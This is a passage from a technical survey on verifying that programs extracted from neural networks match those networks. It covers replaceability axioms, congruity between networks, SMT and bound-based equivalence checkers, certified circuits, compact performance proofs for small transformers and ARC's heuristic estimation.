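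No such limit holds for replaceability in general. A program's first step might always get one bit wrong, while γ ignores that bit because the other values imply it. Replacing only the first step is then harmless. So is replacing only the second, because the test takes the correct bit from the network. But if the second step relies on that bit, running both program steps together can give the wrong answer on every input.

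Interactions like this occur in language models too. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect of replacing several components is the sum of their separate effects plus a term for every group of two or more. On the task of naming the recipient, they replaced the activity of GPT-2 small's attention heads with activity from another prompt. Replacing the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the model's preference for the right name by 4.7, while replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. To catch such interactions, Palumbo and colleagues propose an axiom that covers every combination of replacements, but they say it cannot be evaluated efficiently in its current form.

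Another approach measures how far apart two states are instead of how often they differ. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) requires the explanation of each part to be detailed enough to reconstruct that part to within ε. Small distances can also grow from step to step. If each network step can triple a difference and each program step adds an error of 0.01, the error after four steps can reach 0.01 × (1 + 3 + 9 + 27) = 0.40. This limit holds only if each program step stays within 0.01 on the slightly wrong states it receives from the previous step, so testing it only on the network's own states isn't enough.

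### Comparing networks without a program

The axioms require a program and a choice of α and γ. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks share an interpretation when nobody knows what that interpretation is. An interpretation here is a description of a network's steps at a chosen level of detail. Sun and Toneva call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

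To estimate this, they make altered versions of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then compare activations, measuring how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's. Each round asks two questions: is network A closer to an altered version of itself than to network B, and is B closer to an altered version of itself than to A? If s is the number of "yes" answers over n rounds, the score, called congruity, is

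1 − |s/n − 1|

If the networks share an interpretation, each answer should be "yes" about half the time, so s is about n and the score is close to 1. If each network is always closer to its own altered versions, s is 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six programs for the task, four that sort the numbers and two that look for duplicates, and built 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs that matched a sorting program with one that looks for duplicates averaged 0.01.

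On the task of naming the recipient, the average score was at least 0.73 within each of the GPT-2 and Pythia families, but only 0.13 between them. Earlier circuit studies also found that models in the same family use a consistent method and that the two families differ. A researcher who studies Pythia-160M therefore has some reason to expect the same explanation to hold for Pythia-2.8B, which is much harder to analyse. To draw that inference from the axioms, the researcher would need a program and a separate test on each model.

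However, a high score doesn't identify the shared interpretation or show whether a proposed program is faithful to either network. The score also depends on the altered versions. If the alterations hardly change a network's activations, the network will always be closest to its own versions, and two networks that use the same method will seem to use different ones.

The level of detail also has to be fixed in advance. Sun and Toneva prove that if any level is allowed, two networks with the same outputs always share an interpretation, because one can describe each network as a single step from input to output. The four axioms have the same limitation, because for a program with one step they all reduce to comparing final answers.

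## Equivalence checking by solvers on small networks

Comparing final answers is more informative when it covers every input instead of a sample. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke used a solver to find inputs on which an extracted program got its task wrong. A solver can also search for inputs on which a program and a network disagree, and it can sometimes prove that none exist. So far this works only for small networks or small regions of inputs.

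### Definitions of equivalence

*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos et al., 2022) defines several kinds of equivalence between two networks. The definitions also apply to a network f and a program g, over a stated set of inputs X.

- Strict equivalence: f(x) = g(x) for every x in X.
- ε-equivalence: ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X. The norm ‖·‖ turns the differences between the outputs into one number, often the largest of them.
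- Same-top-label equivalence: for every x in X, f and g give their highest score to the same label.

Strict equivalence is usually too much to expect. If training leaves a weight at 0.9998 where the program has 1, the two already fail.

Neither of the looser definitions implies the other. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 are within 0.02 of scores of 0.49 and 0.51, but the top labels differ. Two systems can also share a top label while their scores are far apart. Under ε-equivalence, errors can add up. If a program is within 0.1 of a pruned network, and the pruned network is within 0.1 of the original, the program may be up to 0.2 away from the original.

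### Turning the question into constraints

To check equivalence, a researcher writes the network and the program as constraints on the same input, then adds a constraint that their outputs differ by too much. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for numbers that satisfy all the constraints. Any solution contains a counterexample to equivalence. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the network and the program are equivalent on the whole domain.

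Suppose a network computes relu(x) + relu(−x − 0.1) and the extracted program returns |x|. Let h₁ and h₂ be the outputs of the two ReLUs, y the network's output and p the program's. The constraints are:

1. (x ≥ 0 and h₁ = x) or (x < 0 and h₁ = 0)
2. (−x − 0.1 ≥ 0 and h₂ = −x − 0.1) or (−x − 0.1 < 0 and h₂ = 0)
3. y = h₁ + h₂
4. (x ≥ 0 and p = x) or (x < 0 and p = −x)
5. y − p > ε or p − y > ε

The two ReLUs and the absolute value have two cases each, which makes eight combinations. Only three of them are possible.

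| Input | Network | Program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | x | x | 0 |
| −0.1 < x < 0 | 0 | −x | between 0 and 0.1 |
| x ≤ −0.1 | −x − 0.1 | −x | 0.1 |

With ε = 0.1, none of the three cases satisfies the last constraint, so the program and the network are ε-equivalent on all real numbers. With ε = 0.05, the solver can return x = −1, where the network gives 0.9 and the program gives 1. Eleftheriadis and colleagues require the difference to be strictly less than ε, so under their definition the program and the network would not be equivalent at ε = 0.1 either.

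### What can and can't be encoded

The same approach works for if-statements, comparisons, minimums, maximums, addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. A loop that always runs the same number of times becomes that many copies of its body, so `flip` on strings of 20 bits becomes 20 copies of an if-statement. A lookup table becomes one case per entry. *Mathematical Programming Models for Exact and Interpretable Formulation of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that linear constraints and yes-or-no variables can express nearly any piecewise-linear operation, including max-pooling, which keeps the largest of a group of activations.

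In *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks*, Preto and Finger (2026) translate whole ReLU networks into Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. "Not A" has the value 1 − A, and one version of "A or B" has the value min(1, A + B). Their method covers networks whose inputs lie between 0 and 1 and whose outputs they clip to the same range. The translation is exact, and its size grows polynomially with the network's, whereas translations by two older methods can grow exponentially. But Preto and Finger acknowledge that people can't necessarily read large formulas. Huang and colleagues had the same problem with their 16-million-line program, which they had to prune.

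Attention is harder to encode because it multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the input. The weights also come from a softmax, and most solvers can't handle its exponentials. One way round this is a piecewise-linear approximation. Eleftheriadis and colleagues trained a steering network with "hard tanh", which cuts off at −1 and 1 instead of levelling off smoothly. But swapping in an approximation after training changes the network, so a proof about the new version may not hold for the original. A softmax at the end causes less trouble if only the top label matters, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

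Some verifiers enclose these functions between simpler upper and lower bounds. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list two that support transformers this way: α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, and PyRAT, which came third. Even when a verifier supports an operation, its bounds may be too loose to prove anything.

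When inputs can be any length, the researcher has to choose a maximum for the solver to check, because each extra symbol adds variables. A proof for strings of up to 50 symbols doesn't cover strings of 51. For some idealized recurrent networks, no algorithm can decide equivalence for inputs of all lengths.

Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Solvers usually treat numbers as exact, but networks typically run in 32-bit or lower-precision arithmetic. At x = −1,500,000, the example network should return 1,499,999.9. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size are 0.125 apart, so the computer rounds the answer to 1,499,999.875. The program returns 1,500,000, so the two outputs differ by 0.125, even though the solver proved that they never differ by more than 0.1. If x stays between −10 and 10, the rounding error is less than a millionth, and a slightly larger ε would cover it. PyRAT's bounds account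 for rounding.

Verifiers can make numerical errors of their own. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) describe a linear solver that returned very different maximums for the same problem, depending on earlier queries. They therefore used an exact solver to confirm that a case was impossible before discarding it. Such errors are more dangerous in proofs than in counterexamples, since anyone can check a counterexample by running it. The competition's rules reflect this by requiring a verifier that reports a violation to supply a working counterexample if another verifier disagrees. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

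### How hard the problem is

Every ReLU can double the number of cases, so comparing two networks with 150 ReLUs each can involve up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most are impossible, as in the example, but the solver still has to rule them out.

Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. A counterexample is quick to check, but, as with exact equivalence, no known method can efficiently prove in every case that none exists. They started from the problem of deciding whether a single network can ever produce an output that meets some condition, which was already known to be hard. They then built a second network that behaves differently from the first only when the condition holds, so an efficient equivalence checker could also solve the original problem. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Revisiting Differential Verification*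 that same-top-label equivalence is also coNP-complete.

These results concern the worst case, but solvers can also fail on ordinary small networks. Eleftheriadis and colleagues ran the SMT solver Z3 on a laptop, with a limit of ten minutes per query. They trained networks to recognize strings of ten bits with at least three ones in a row, then compared networks with one hidden layer to networks with two. The largest pair that Z3 proved to have the same top label had 457 and 437 parameters (weights and biases), and the proof took 182 seconds. Z3 found a counterexample for a pair with about 2,000 parameters each in 450 seconds, but gave no answer for larger pairs. There are only 1,024 strings of ten bits, so running both networks on all of them would have been much faster.

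Checking every possible image isn't feasible. Eleftheriadis and colleagues compared a digit classifier with 7,960 parameters with a copy that had one parameter changed. The solver Z3 proved in 30 seconds that no output differed by as much as 10, a very loose tolerance. After they changed a second parameter, Z3 returned no result within ten minutes. Yet it confirmed in about 25 minutes that two identical networks with 5.6 million parameters were equivalent, so the difficulty depends on more than size.

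In 2021, Teuber and colleagues did better by passing whole sets of inputs through both networks and splitting a set only when a ReLU required it. They tested their verifier, NNEquiv, on aircraft collision-avoidance networks; the originals have five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. On selected regions of inputs, NNEquiv proved in 85 to 327 seconds that retrained or smaller versions stayed within 0.05 of the originals. MILPEquiv, an earlier verifier, ran out of time after three hours on three of the four network pairs. Proofs took longer as the tolerance ε got smaller.

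Counterexamples were easier to find. The researchers chose 900 regions known to contain a disagreement and allowed two minutes for each. NNEquiv found a counterexample in 890 of them, and the better of two versions of MILPEquiv found one in 315.

Equivalence checks for much larger transformers compare two implementations of the same model, rather than a network and a program extracted from it. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that compares implementations in different software libraries by matching their operations and gradually merging the parts that agree. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new problems that developers later confirmed. The approach depends on both implementations having the same weights and doing nearly the same calculation, while an extracted program is useful because it is simpler than the network.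 Even when comparing such implementations, the tool can test some combined attention operations only on random inputs.

### Bounding the difference

Most recent verifiers avoid examining every case by computing, for each neuron, a range certain to contain every value the neuron can take, though it may also contain values that never occur. If the final range is narrow enough, the proof is complete. If it's too wide, the apparent violation may be a false alarm, which the verifier can check by running the suspicious input. It can also use branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts, such as "this ReLU's input is positive" and "this ReLU's input is negative", and computes tighter ranges for each.

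Computing the ranges of two systems separately and then subtracting them gives a poor bound on their difference. In the earlier example, the program |x| equals relu(x) + relu(−x). If x lies between −1 and 1, each of the program's ReLUs can reach 1, so the program's computed range is 0 to 2. The network's computed range is 0 to 1.9. These ranges allow the two outputs to differ by as much as 2.

A better method tracks the difference between the program's values and the network's. The two have the same weights and differ only in the 0.1 that the network subtracts before its second ReLU. A ReLU never makes a difference larger, so the outputs are at most 0.1 apart. This proves ε-equivalence without splitting the problem into cases.

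Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, give the general rule for a layer:

δₖ = (Wₖ − W′ₖ) x̂ₖ₋₁ + W′ₖ δ̂ₖ₋₁ + (bₖ − b′ₖ)

Here W and b are the weights and biases of the first network, W′ and b′ are those of the second, and x̂ₖ₋₁ is the list of activations entering layer k of the first network. The two networks' values differ by δ̂ₖ₋₁ on entering layer k and by δₖ before its ReLUs. If the weights are similar, the first and last terms are small.

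In 2024, Teuber, Kern and colleagues introduced VeryDiff, a verifier that combines this idea with repeated splitting of the input region. They compared it with other verifiers on collision-avoidance networks and digit classifiers, pairing each network with a pruned version that in some cases was trained further. The table shows how many ε-equivalence queries each verifier settled.

| Verifier | Aircraft: proofs | Aircraft: counterexamples | Digits: proofs | Digits: counterexamples |
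|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |

VeryDiff was typically about 15 times as fast as α,β-CROWN on aircraft queries that both could settle. But α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples for digits, probably because it also runs attacks designed to find them.

All these tests compared one network with another. Teuber and colleagues note that the advantage of tracking differences may shrink as the weights become less similar, which is a problem for extracted programs. The program |x| corresponds to its network neuron by neuron, but most readable programs won't. The programs that Huang and colleagues pruned from transformers stay closer to the original weights, but VeryDiff can't check them because they contain attention and it handles only piecewise-linear networks.

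Tracking differences also doesn't help with same-top-label equivalence. When two labels are nearly tied, even a tiny difference can change which one wins. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker condition: the second network must give the same top label whenever the first has a confidence of at least δ. If the first network's confidence in label i is at least δ, its scores before the softmax satisfy

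zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ)) for every other label j

When the first network is 90% confident in a label, that label's score is at least ln 9, or about 2.2, above every other score. The second network must then choose the same label if each of its scores is within about 1.1 of the first network's. On classifiers for particle physics, VeryDiff proved 77 queries of this kind and α,β-CROWN proved 18. Some of the guarantees applied only at a confidence of 99.99999% or more, which may exclude most inputs. The condition also allows the networks to disagree on any input where the first network is unsure.

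### Verifiers from 2026

SimCert relaxes the requirement in another way, by guaranteeing ε-equivalence on at least a stated share of a region. A pruned or lower-precision network can therefore pass despite a few rare disagreements. The method bounds the difference between the two networks' outputs, then uses an inequality from probability theory to calculate how often that difference stays within ε. The guarantee holds for the input distribution the researcher assumes, usually a uniform one.

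The resulting figure can be much lower than the bounds justify. In one example, a single input x is uniform between −1 and 1, and the difference between the networks lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. With ε = 0.5, an older inequality guarantees agreement on 13.9% of inputs, and SimCert's guarantees 23.6%. But the lower bound drops below −0.5 only when x is less than about −0.56, and the upper bound never reaches 0.5, so the same bounds guarantee agreement on 77.8% of inputs. This direct calculation is easy with one input but gets harder with many. Running 3,000 random tests without finding a disagreement would support a figure of 99.9%, though only with 95% confidence.

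*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of a single network. Its verifier, SABRE, checks whether similar inputs always lead to similar outputs across a whole input domain. When the ranges it computes are too wide, SABRE splits on the difference between a neuron's values in the two runs. On 817 problems, this solved more cases than splitting on single neurons. This kind of split might also help when comparing a program with a network, but SABRE wasn't tested on that. Fukuda and colleagues say that verifying relations between runs is still much underexplored.

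### Certified circuits

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) apply a verifier to circuits in image classifiers. They require a circuit's output scores to stay within a tolerance of the full network's scores for every image within a small distance of a given one, which is a case of ε-equivalence.

The researchers join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, so that a verifier designed for single networks can compare the two. Both halves receive the same image. In the copy, the researchers fix every component outside the circuit at a constant value, such as zero. They then use α,β-CROWN to check whether the two sets of scores can differ by more than the tolerance anywhere in the region.

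To find a circuit, they started with the whole network and tried removing one component at a time, leaving it out only if the verifier could certify the smaller circuit. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked sampled inputs instead of using the verifier, then measured how often the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance over the whole region. They found 100 circuits with each method on each data set. The components were neurons for the digits and, for the other images, convolutional filters, which detect local patterns.

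| Images | Held over the region, sampled | Held over the region, certified | Average size, sampled and certified | Average time, sampled and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.23 s and 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.31 s and 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.11 s and 991 s |
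| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 s and 180 s |

The certified circuits score 100% by construction, so the informative results are how often sampling failed, even within a small region around known images, and how few extra components were needed to fix this. On traffic signs, certified circuits were only about 2% larger on average. However, certification was slow, taking about 50 minutes for a CIFAR-10 circuit.

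A second test fixes the circuit's input image and lets the omitted components take any values they could have on images in a region. The two halves of the joined network receive different images, and the circuit's half copies the omitted components' activity from the full network's half. On CIFAR-10, circuits found by setting this activity to zero passed in 46.4% of cases, and those found by setting it to its average passed in 33.3%. Certified circuits were about the same size but took an average of 90 minutes to find.

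Removing one component at a time can leave a circuit larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which three components output x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network combines them with XOR. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the answer is x₂. Removing either copy alone gives a wrong answer, so the search keeps both, even though removing both wouldn't change the answer. They prove that this can't happen if adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. Under certain conditions, requiring a circuit to pass both tests ensures this property.

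Certifying the circuit shows that 19 filters are enough to reproduce the network's scores, but not what those filters compute. To get source code, someone would have to write a program for the filters and then check it against the circuit, which is another equivalence problem.

The small regions are a more serious limit. If a classifier labels every image in a region "cat", a solver would correctly certify that a one-line program that always returns "cat" matches the classifier's top label there, although the program ignores the image. Matching the scores to within a tolerance is harder, but a program that returns constant scores could still pass if the classifier's scores vary little between nearly identical images. A certificate for the region around one photograph of a cat also doesn't cover a photograph of the same cat from another angle.

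## Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They proved performance bounds that cover every input, rather than certifying small regions of inputs. By working out what the weights do, they found compact proofs, which need far less computation than running the network on every input.

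### Attending and copying

Each network has one layer with a single attention head, and no feed-forward block or layer normalization. It gives its answer at the last of the four positions. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds, each on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all inputs.

Multiplying the weight matrices together gives a few larger matrices that a person can read, as in the programs that Huang and colleagues extracted. One of these matrices holds the attention scores from each possible last number to each input number. The score hardly depends on the last number, but it rises by about 1.24 when the input number increases by 1. After softmax, each number therefore gets about e^1.24 ≈ 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it.

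A second matrix shows how attending to a number changes the output scores. Attending to a number above about 6 raises that number's own score the most, so the head copies what it attends to. Smaller numbers don't follow this pattern reliably, but fewer than one random input in 5,000 contains only such numbers. The remaining matrices have little effect. For example, removing the influence of position on attention left the average accuracy at 99.93%.

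In Python, the algorithm could look like this:

```python
def attend_and_copy(numbers):
    score = [0] * 64
    for n in numbers:
        score[n] += 3.4 ** n
    return score.index(max(score))
```

On the input 30, 29, 29, 29, the 30 gets 3.4 units of attention for every 3 that the three 29s get together, so the program correctly returns 30. The network could get such a close case wrong, because it has small terms, left out of the program, that might change the answer.

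A list of four numbers can contain at most three copies of the second-largest value, so `attend_and_copy` always returns the largest number, as Python's built-in `max` does. A proof that the network is right on at least 95% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs therefore also proves that it agrees with both programs on at least 95% of them. The proof gives no reason to prefer either program as a description of the network's steps.

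### A proof that runs on the weights

Each proof has two parts. The first is a computation that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument, written by hand, that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation, and don't count the work of finding the proof. They treat numbers as exact in the argument and leave rounding errors to future work.

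The argument holds because Gross and colleagues replace any activity the interpretation doesn't explain with whatever values would reduce accuracy most. They call this pessimal ablation. Ordinary ablation uses zero or an average instead. Suppose the explained parts of a network put the right answer ahead by at least 5 on some group of inputs. If the unexplained parts can shift that lead by at most 3, the network is right on the whole group. If they might shift it by 6, the whole group counts as wrong, even if the network gets most of it right.

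The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on each network. The table shows three of them, with averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | What it checks | Proved accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | Combinations of three numbers | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | Combinations of two numbers | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input, so it gives the exact accuracy without any interpretation. Running the network on only half the inputs shortens the proof, also without any interpretation, but can prove an accuracy of at most 50%. An interpretation is useful only if it gives a better trade-off between the length of the proof and the accuracy it proves.

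The cubic proof relies on the way attention combines numbers. Once the last number is fixed, and leaving position aside, each number in the input adds a fixed amount to the right answer's lead over any particular wrong answer. (A positive scaling factor also changes, but it can't change which answer scores higher.) Suppose that in the input 50, 10, 40, 20, the 50 and the 20 together add 9 to the lead of "50" over "40", the 10 subtracts 1 and the 40 subtracts 4, which makes the lead 4. Replacing the 40 with a second 10 would make the lead 7, and replacing the 10 with a second 40 would make it 1. Since 4 is the average of 7 and 1, the lead must be positive on the original input if it is positive on the other two.

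The proof therefore only needs to check inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other number. The number of cases grows with 64³, or about 262,000, instead of 64⁴. The researchers also assume the worst order for the numbers, which weakens the proof only slightly because position hardly matters. The proof needs about 4 million times fewer operations than brute force. On average, it leaves agreement unproved on about 787,000 inputs, while the networks fail on only about 13,000.

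The sub-cubic proof avoids checking every combination of three numbers. It groups the numbers well below the largest one and assumes the worst case within that group. It also bounds the last number's direct effect on the output without considering which number is the largest. These simplifications make the proof about 16 times shorter than the cubic one but leave almost 30% of inputs unproved.

The cubic method also works for longer lists. Gross and colleagues trained 604 more networks, on lists of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For lists of 20 numbers from 0 to 63, the brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

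### Why shorter proofs give weaker bounds

If a proof has to assume the worst about each small error, it may have to allow for a large total error. Suppose the explained parts of a network put the right answer ahead by 3, and 100 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.1. If the signs are random, the total of these terms is usually between −2 and 2, so the network is nearly always right. But a proof that uses only the size of each term has to allow for a total of −10, so it can't guarantee the right answer on any input.

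Sometimes the worst cases can't occur together. For example, one term might be 10 when the last number is 3 and −10 when it is 8, while another term is −10 and 10 in the same cases. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −20. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average effect of the shared number from one term to the other before taking the minimums. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9% instead of 70.2%, with about the same amount of computation.

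Errors grow faster when matrices are multiplied, and the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The researchers removed the main patterns from each matrix, leaving remainders that looked like noise. For the network they studied most closely, they then compared ways to bound how much the product of these remainders could change the difference between two numbers' attention scores. For comparison, raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7.

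| How the effect is bounded | Largest possible effect |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 |
| Multiply out only part of the product | 5.7 |
| Multiply out nothing, but use the sizes of individual entries | 97 |
| Multiply out nothing, and use one overall size for each matrix | 2,732 |

The true effect is harmless, but calculating it requires the multiplications that a short proof is meant to avoid. The bound allows for an error of 97, or about 14 steps of 7, so a proof that uses it can rely on the attention scores only if the largest number is at least 14 above every other distinct number. This is true of about 40% of inputs. Across all the networks, changing from the second method to the third reduced the average proved accuracy from 67.5% to 31.6%.

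A low bound can therefore mean that the researchers don't know why the errors cancel, even when the program and the network rarely disagree. Among proofs of the same type, the bounds were tighter for networks whose attention scores were closer to the simple pattern in `attend_and_copy`. This relationship was loose, but it supports using the bounds to compare how well an interpretation fits different networks.

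Random testing estimates match accuracy with much less effort. In episode *40* of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked Gross why anyone would want a proof instead. Gross wants proofs to cover rare inputs and to provide a way to grade explanations written by AI systems. It is hard to know whether to trust a list of neuron labels, but a proof can be graded by its length and the tightness of its bound, which are difficult to fake.

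### Failed bounds on group-operation networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used this method to choose between explanations in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members, subject to a few conditions. Their group was the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to predict the result for all 14,400 pairs.

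According to one earlier study, such networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. According to another, each neuron gives the same value to all rearrangements within a family called a coset. Wu and colleagues found a more detailed structure that accounts for both observations. Every rearrangement of five objects also rearranges five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and in many networks each of the 25 ordered pairs of points has its own neuron or group of neurons.

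In an idealized network built this way, the score of a possible answer z for inputs x and y depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. The rearrangement x⁻¹zy⁻¹ moves nothing if and only if z is correct. Every pair of inputs therefore produces the same 120 scores in a different order, so running the idealized network on one pair is enough to check all 14,400 pairs.

The proof then bounds the distance between the real network's scores and the idealized ones, which is a form of ε-equivalence. The real network gives the right answer on any input where every score differs from its idealized value by less than half the right answer's lead in the idealized scores.

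The method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but the average bound was only 50.4% because most of the others got a bound of 0%. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with poor bounds had a different structure. In some, a list of numbers varied between pairs of points when it should have been the same for every pair, and these networks also had higher loss and larger weights. In others, some pairs of points had no neuron. The 55 networks with neither problem had an average bound of 91.7%.

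The coset explanation produced a bound of 0% for every network. The study that proposed it had supported it with interventions on the networks, but when Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that the explanation couldn't describe, the results pointed in the same direction. The interventions were therefore weak evidence for the explanation. The 0% bound isn't strong evidence against it, though, because the researchers may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when turning the explanation into a proof.

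The proofs saved a modest amount of time, taking 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every pair. The saving would increase for larger groups, because the time the proofs take grows with the square of the group's size, while the time to run every pair grows with the cube.

### Feed-forward blocks and larger networks

The networks that find the largest number have no feed-forward blocks, whose nonlinear functions make them harder to summarize. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies such a block in transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. These networks turn the inputs a and b into angles. Earlier researchers had run the block on every input and established what it does to the angles, but not how its 512 neurons do it.

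Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle of angles φ, c is a possible answer, and k sets how fast the angles turn. The right side is largest when c is the correct remainder. Each neuron acts like one rectangle in the usual approximation to the area under a curve. Its angle sets where it samples the curve's height, and its weights set the rectangle's width.

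A curve with a limited slope can't move far from its measured height within a narrow rectangle. This gives a bound on the approximation error that holds for all inputs and can be computed in one pass over the neurons. In the main network, the proved bound on the relative error was between 48% and 70%, depending on k, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. The gap arises because some rectangles overlap and others leave spaces, and the researchers have no quick way to show how far these errors cancel. The bound covers only one part of the calculation, so it doesn't guarantee the whole network's accuracy.

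Of 151 networks trained from different seeds, 100 had neurons whose input and output frequencies all matched. Yip and colleagues tested each main frequency of these networks separately, and in 82% of the 358 cases the actual errors were below 10%. The median proved error bound for these cases was 40%, compared with 85% for a bound that ignores the interpretation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds of this kind for much larger models. In the interview with Filan, Gross describes noise as the main obstacle and distinguishes two kinds. The first kind is activity that has no useful effect anywhere. Further training might remove it, but a proof would then apply to the retrained network, not the original. The second kind is noise for one calculation but essential to another, so training can't simply remove it. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions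 usually interfere very little, but proving this for a large collection requires checking every pair.

Gross was also trying to build proofs from crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of all layers together. A crosscoder describes each input as a short list of features, from which one can calculate an approximate output without running most of the network. The proof then has to bound the difference between this output and the real one. To do that with less computation than running the network on every input, it has to treat features separately and bound how much they affect one another.

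### Estimating the typical case

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, thinks that proofs will never work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the difficulty is proving that structure is absent. For example, the digits of π look random, so it is sensible to estimate that a tenth of them are 0, but nobody has been able to prove this.

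ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which assumes no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For the 100 unexplained terms of size 0.1, it would treat the signs as independent coin flips and estimate that they overturn a lead of 3 on roughly one input in 1,000. For the networks that find the largest number, ARC produced estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

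The estimate can be wrong in either direction. If all 100 terms turn negative together on certain inputs, the network fails on those inputs, but the coin-flip estimate doesn't reveal it. ARC accepts that new evidence can overturn a heuristic explanation and hopes that a thorough search for structure will make this unlikely. It expects to run the search alongside training, partly to catch backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs).

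ARC scores these explanations by adding the number of bits needed to state the explanation to the bits of surprise that remain. In its example, a circuit of logic gates outputs "true" on all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, the surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which is true three quarters of the time on random inputs, reduces the total to about 107 bits. Stating that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise, because "A or not A" is always true. Here the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect that in general.

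More recently, ARC has concentrated on making better estimates than random sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that sampling is extremely slow when the events that matter are rare. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, describes the conjecture behind it, which is that a method that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate anything sampling can, at least as well.

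In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* achieved this for networks with random weights. Its method calculates an approximate probability distribution for the activations in each layer, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes estimated the average output as accurately as sampling did, while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also estimate some probabilities 100 times lower than sampling could usefully measure, with an error below 30%. However, its performance got worse as networks got deeper, and it often took longer to run than sampling because ARC hadn't optimized it for the hardware.

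The method depends on the weights being random and ignores the kind of structure that training creates. ARC hopes to add a description of this structure and update it at each training step. That is still a distant goal, even for very small trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks, includes one with 432 parameters, and ARC says that even matching random sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

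## What a safety claim requires of the match

The proofs and estimates for small networks concern how often a network gives the right answer. A safety claim might instead say that a network rarely approves a dangerous request, or that it never does. An extracted program offers an indirect way to establish such a claim:

1. The program has safety property S.
2. The network matches the program.
3. Therefore the network has S.

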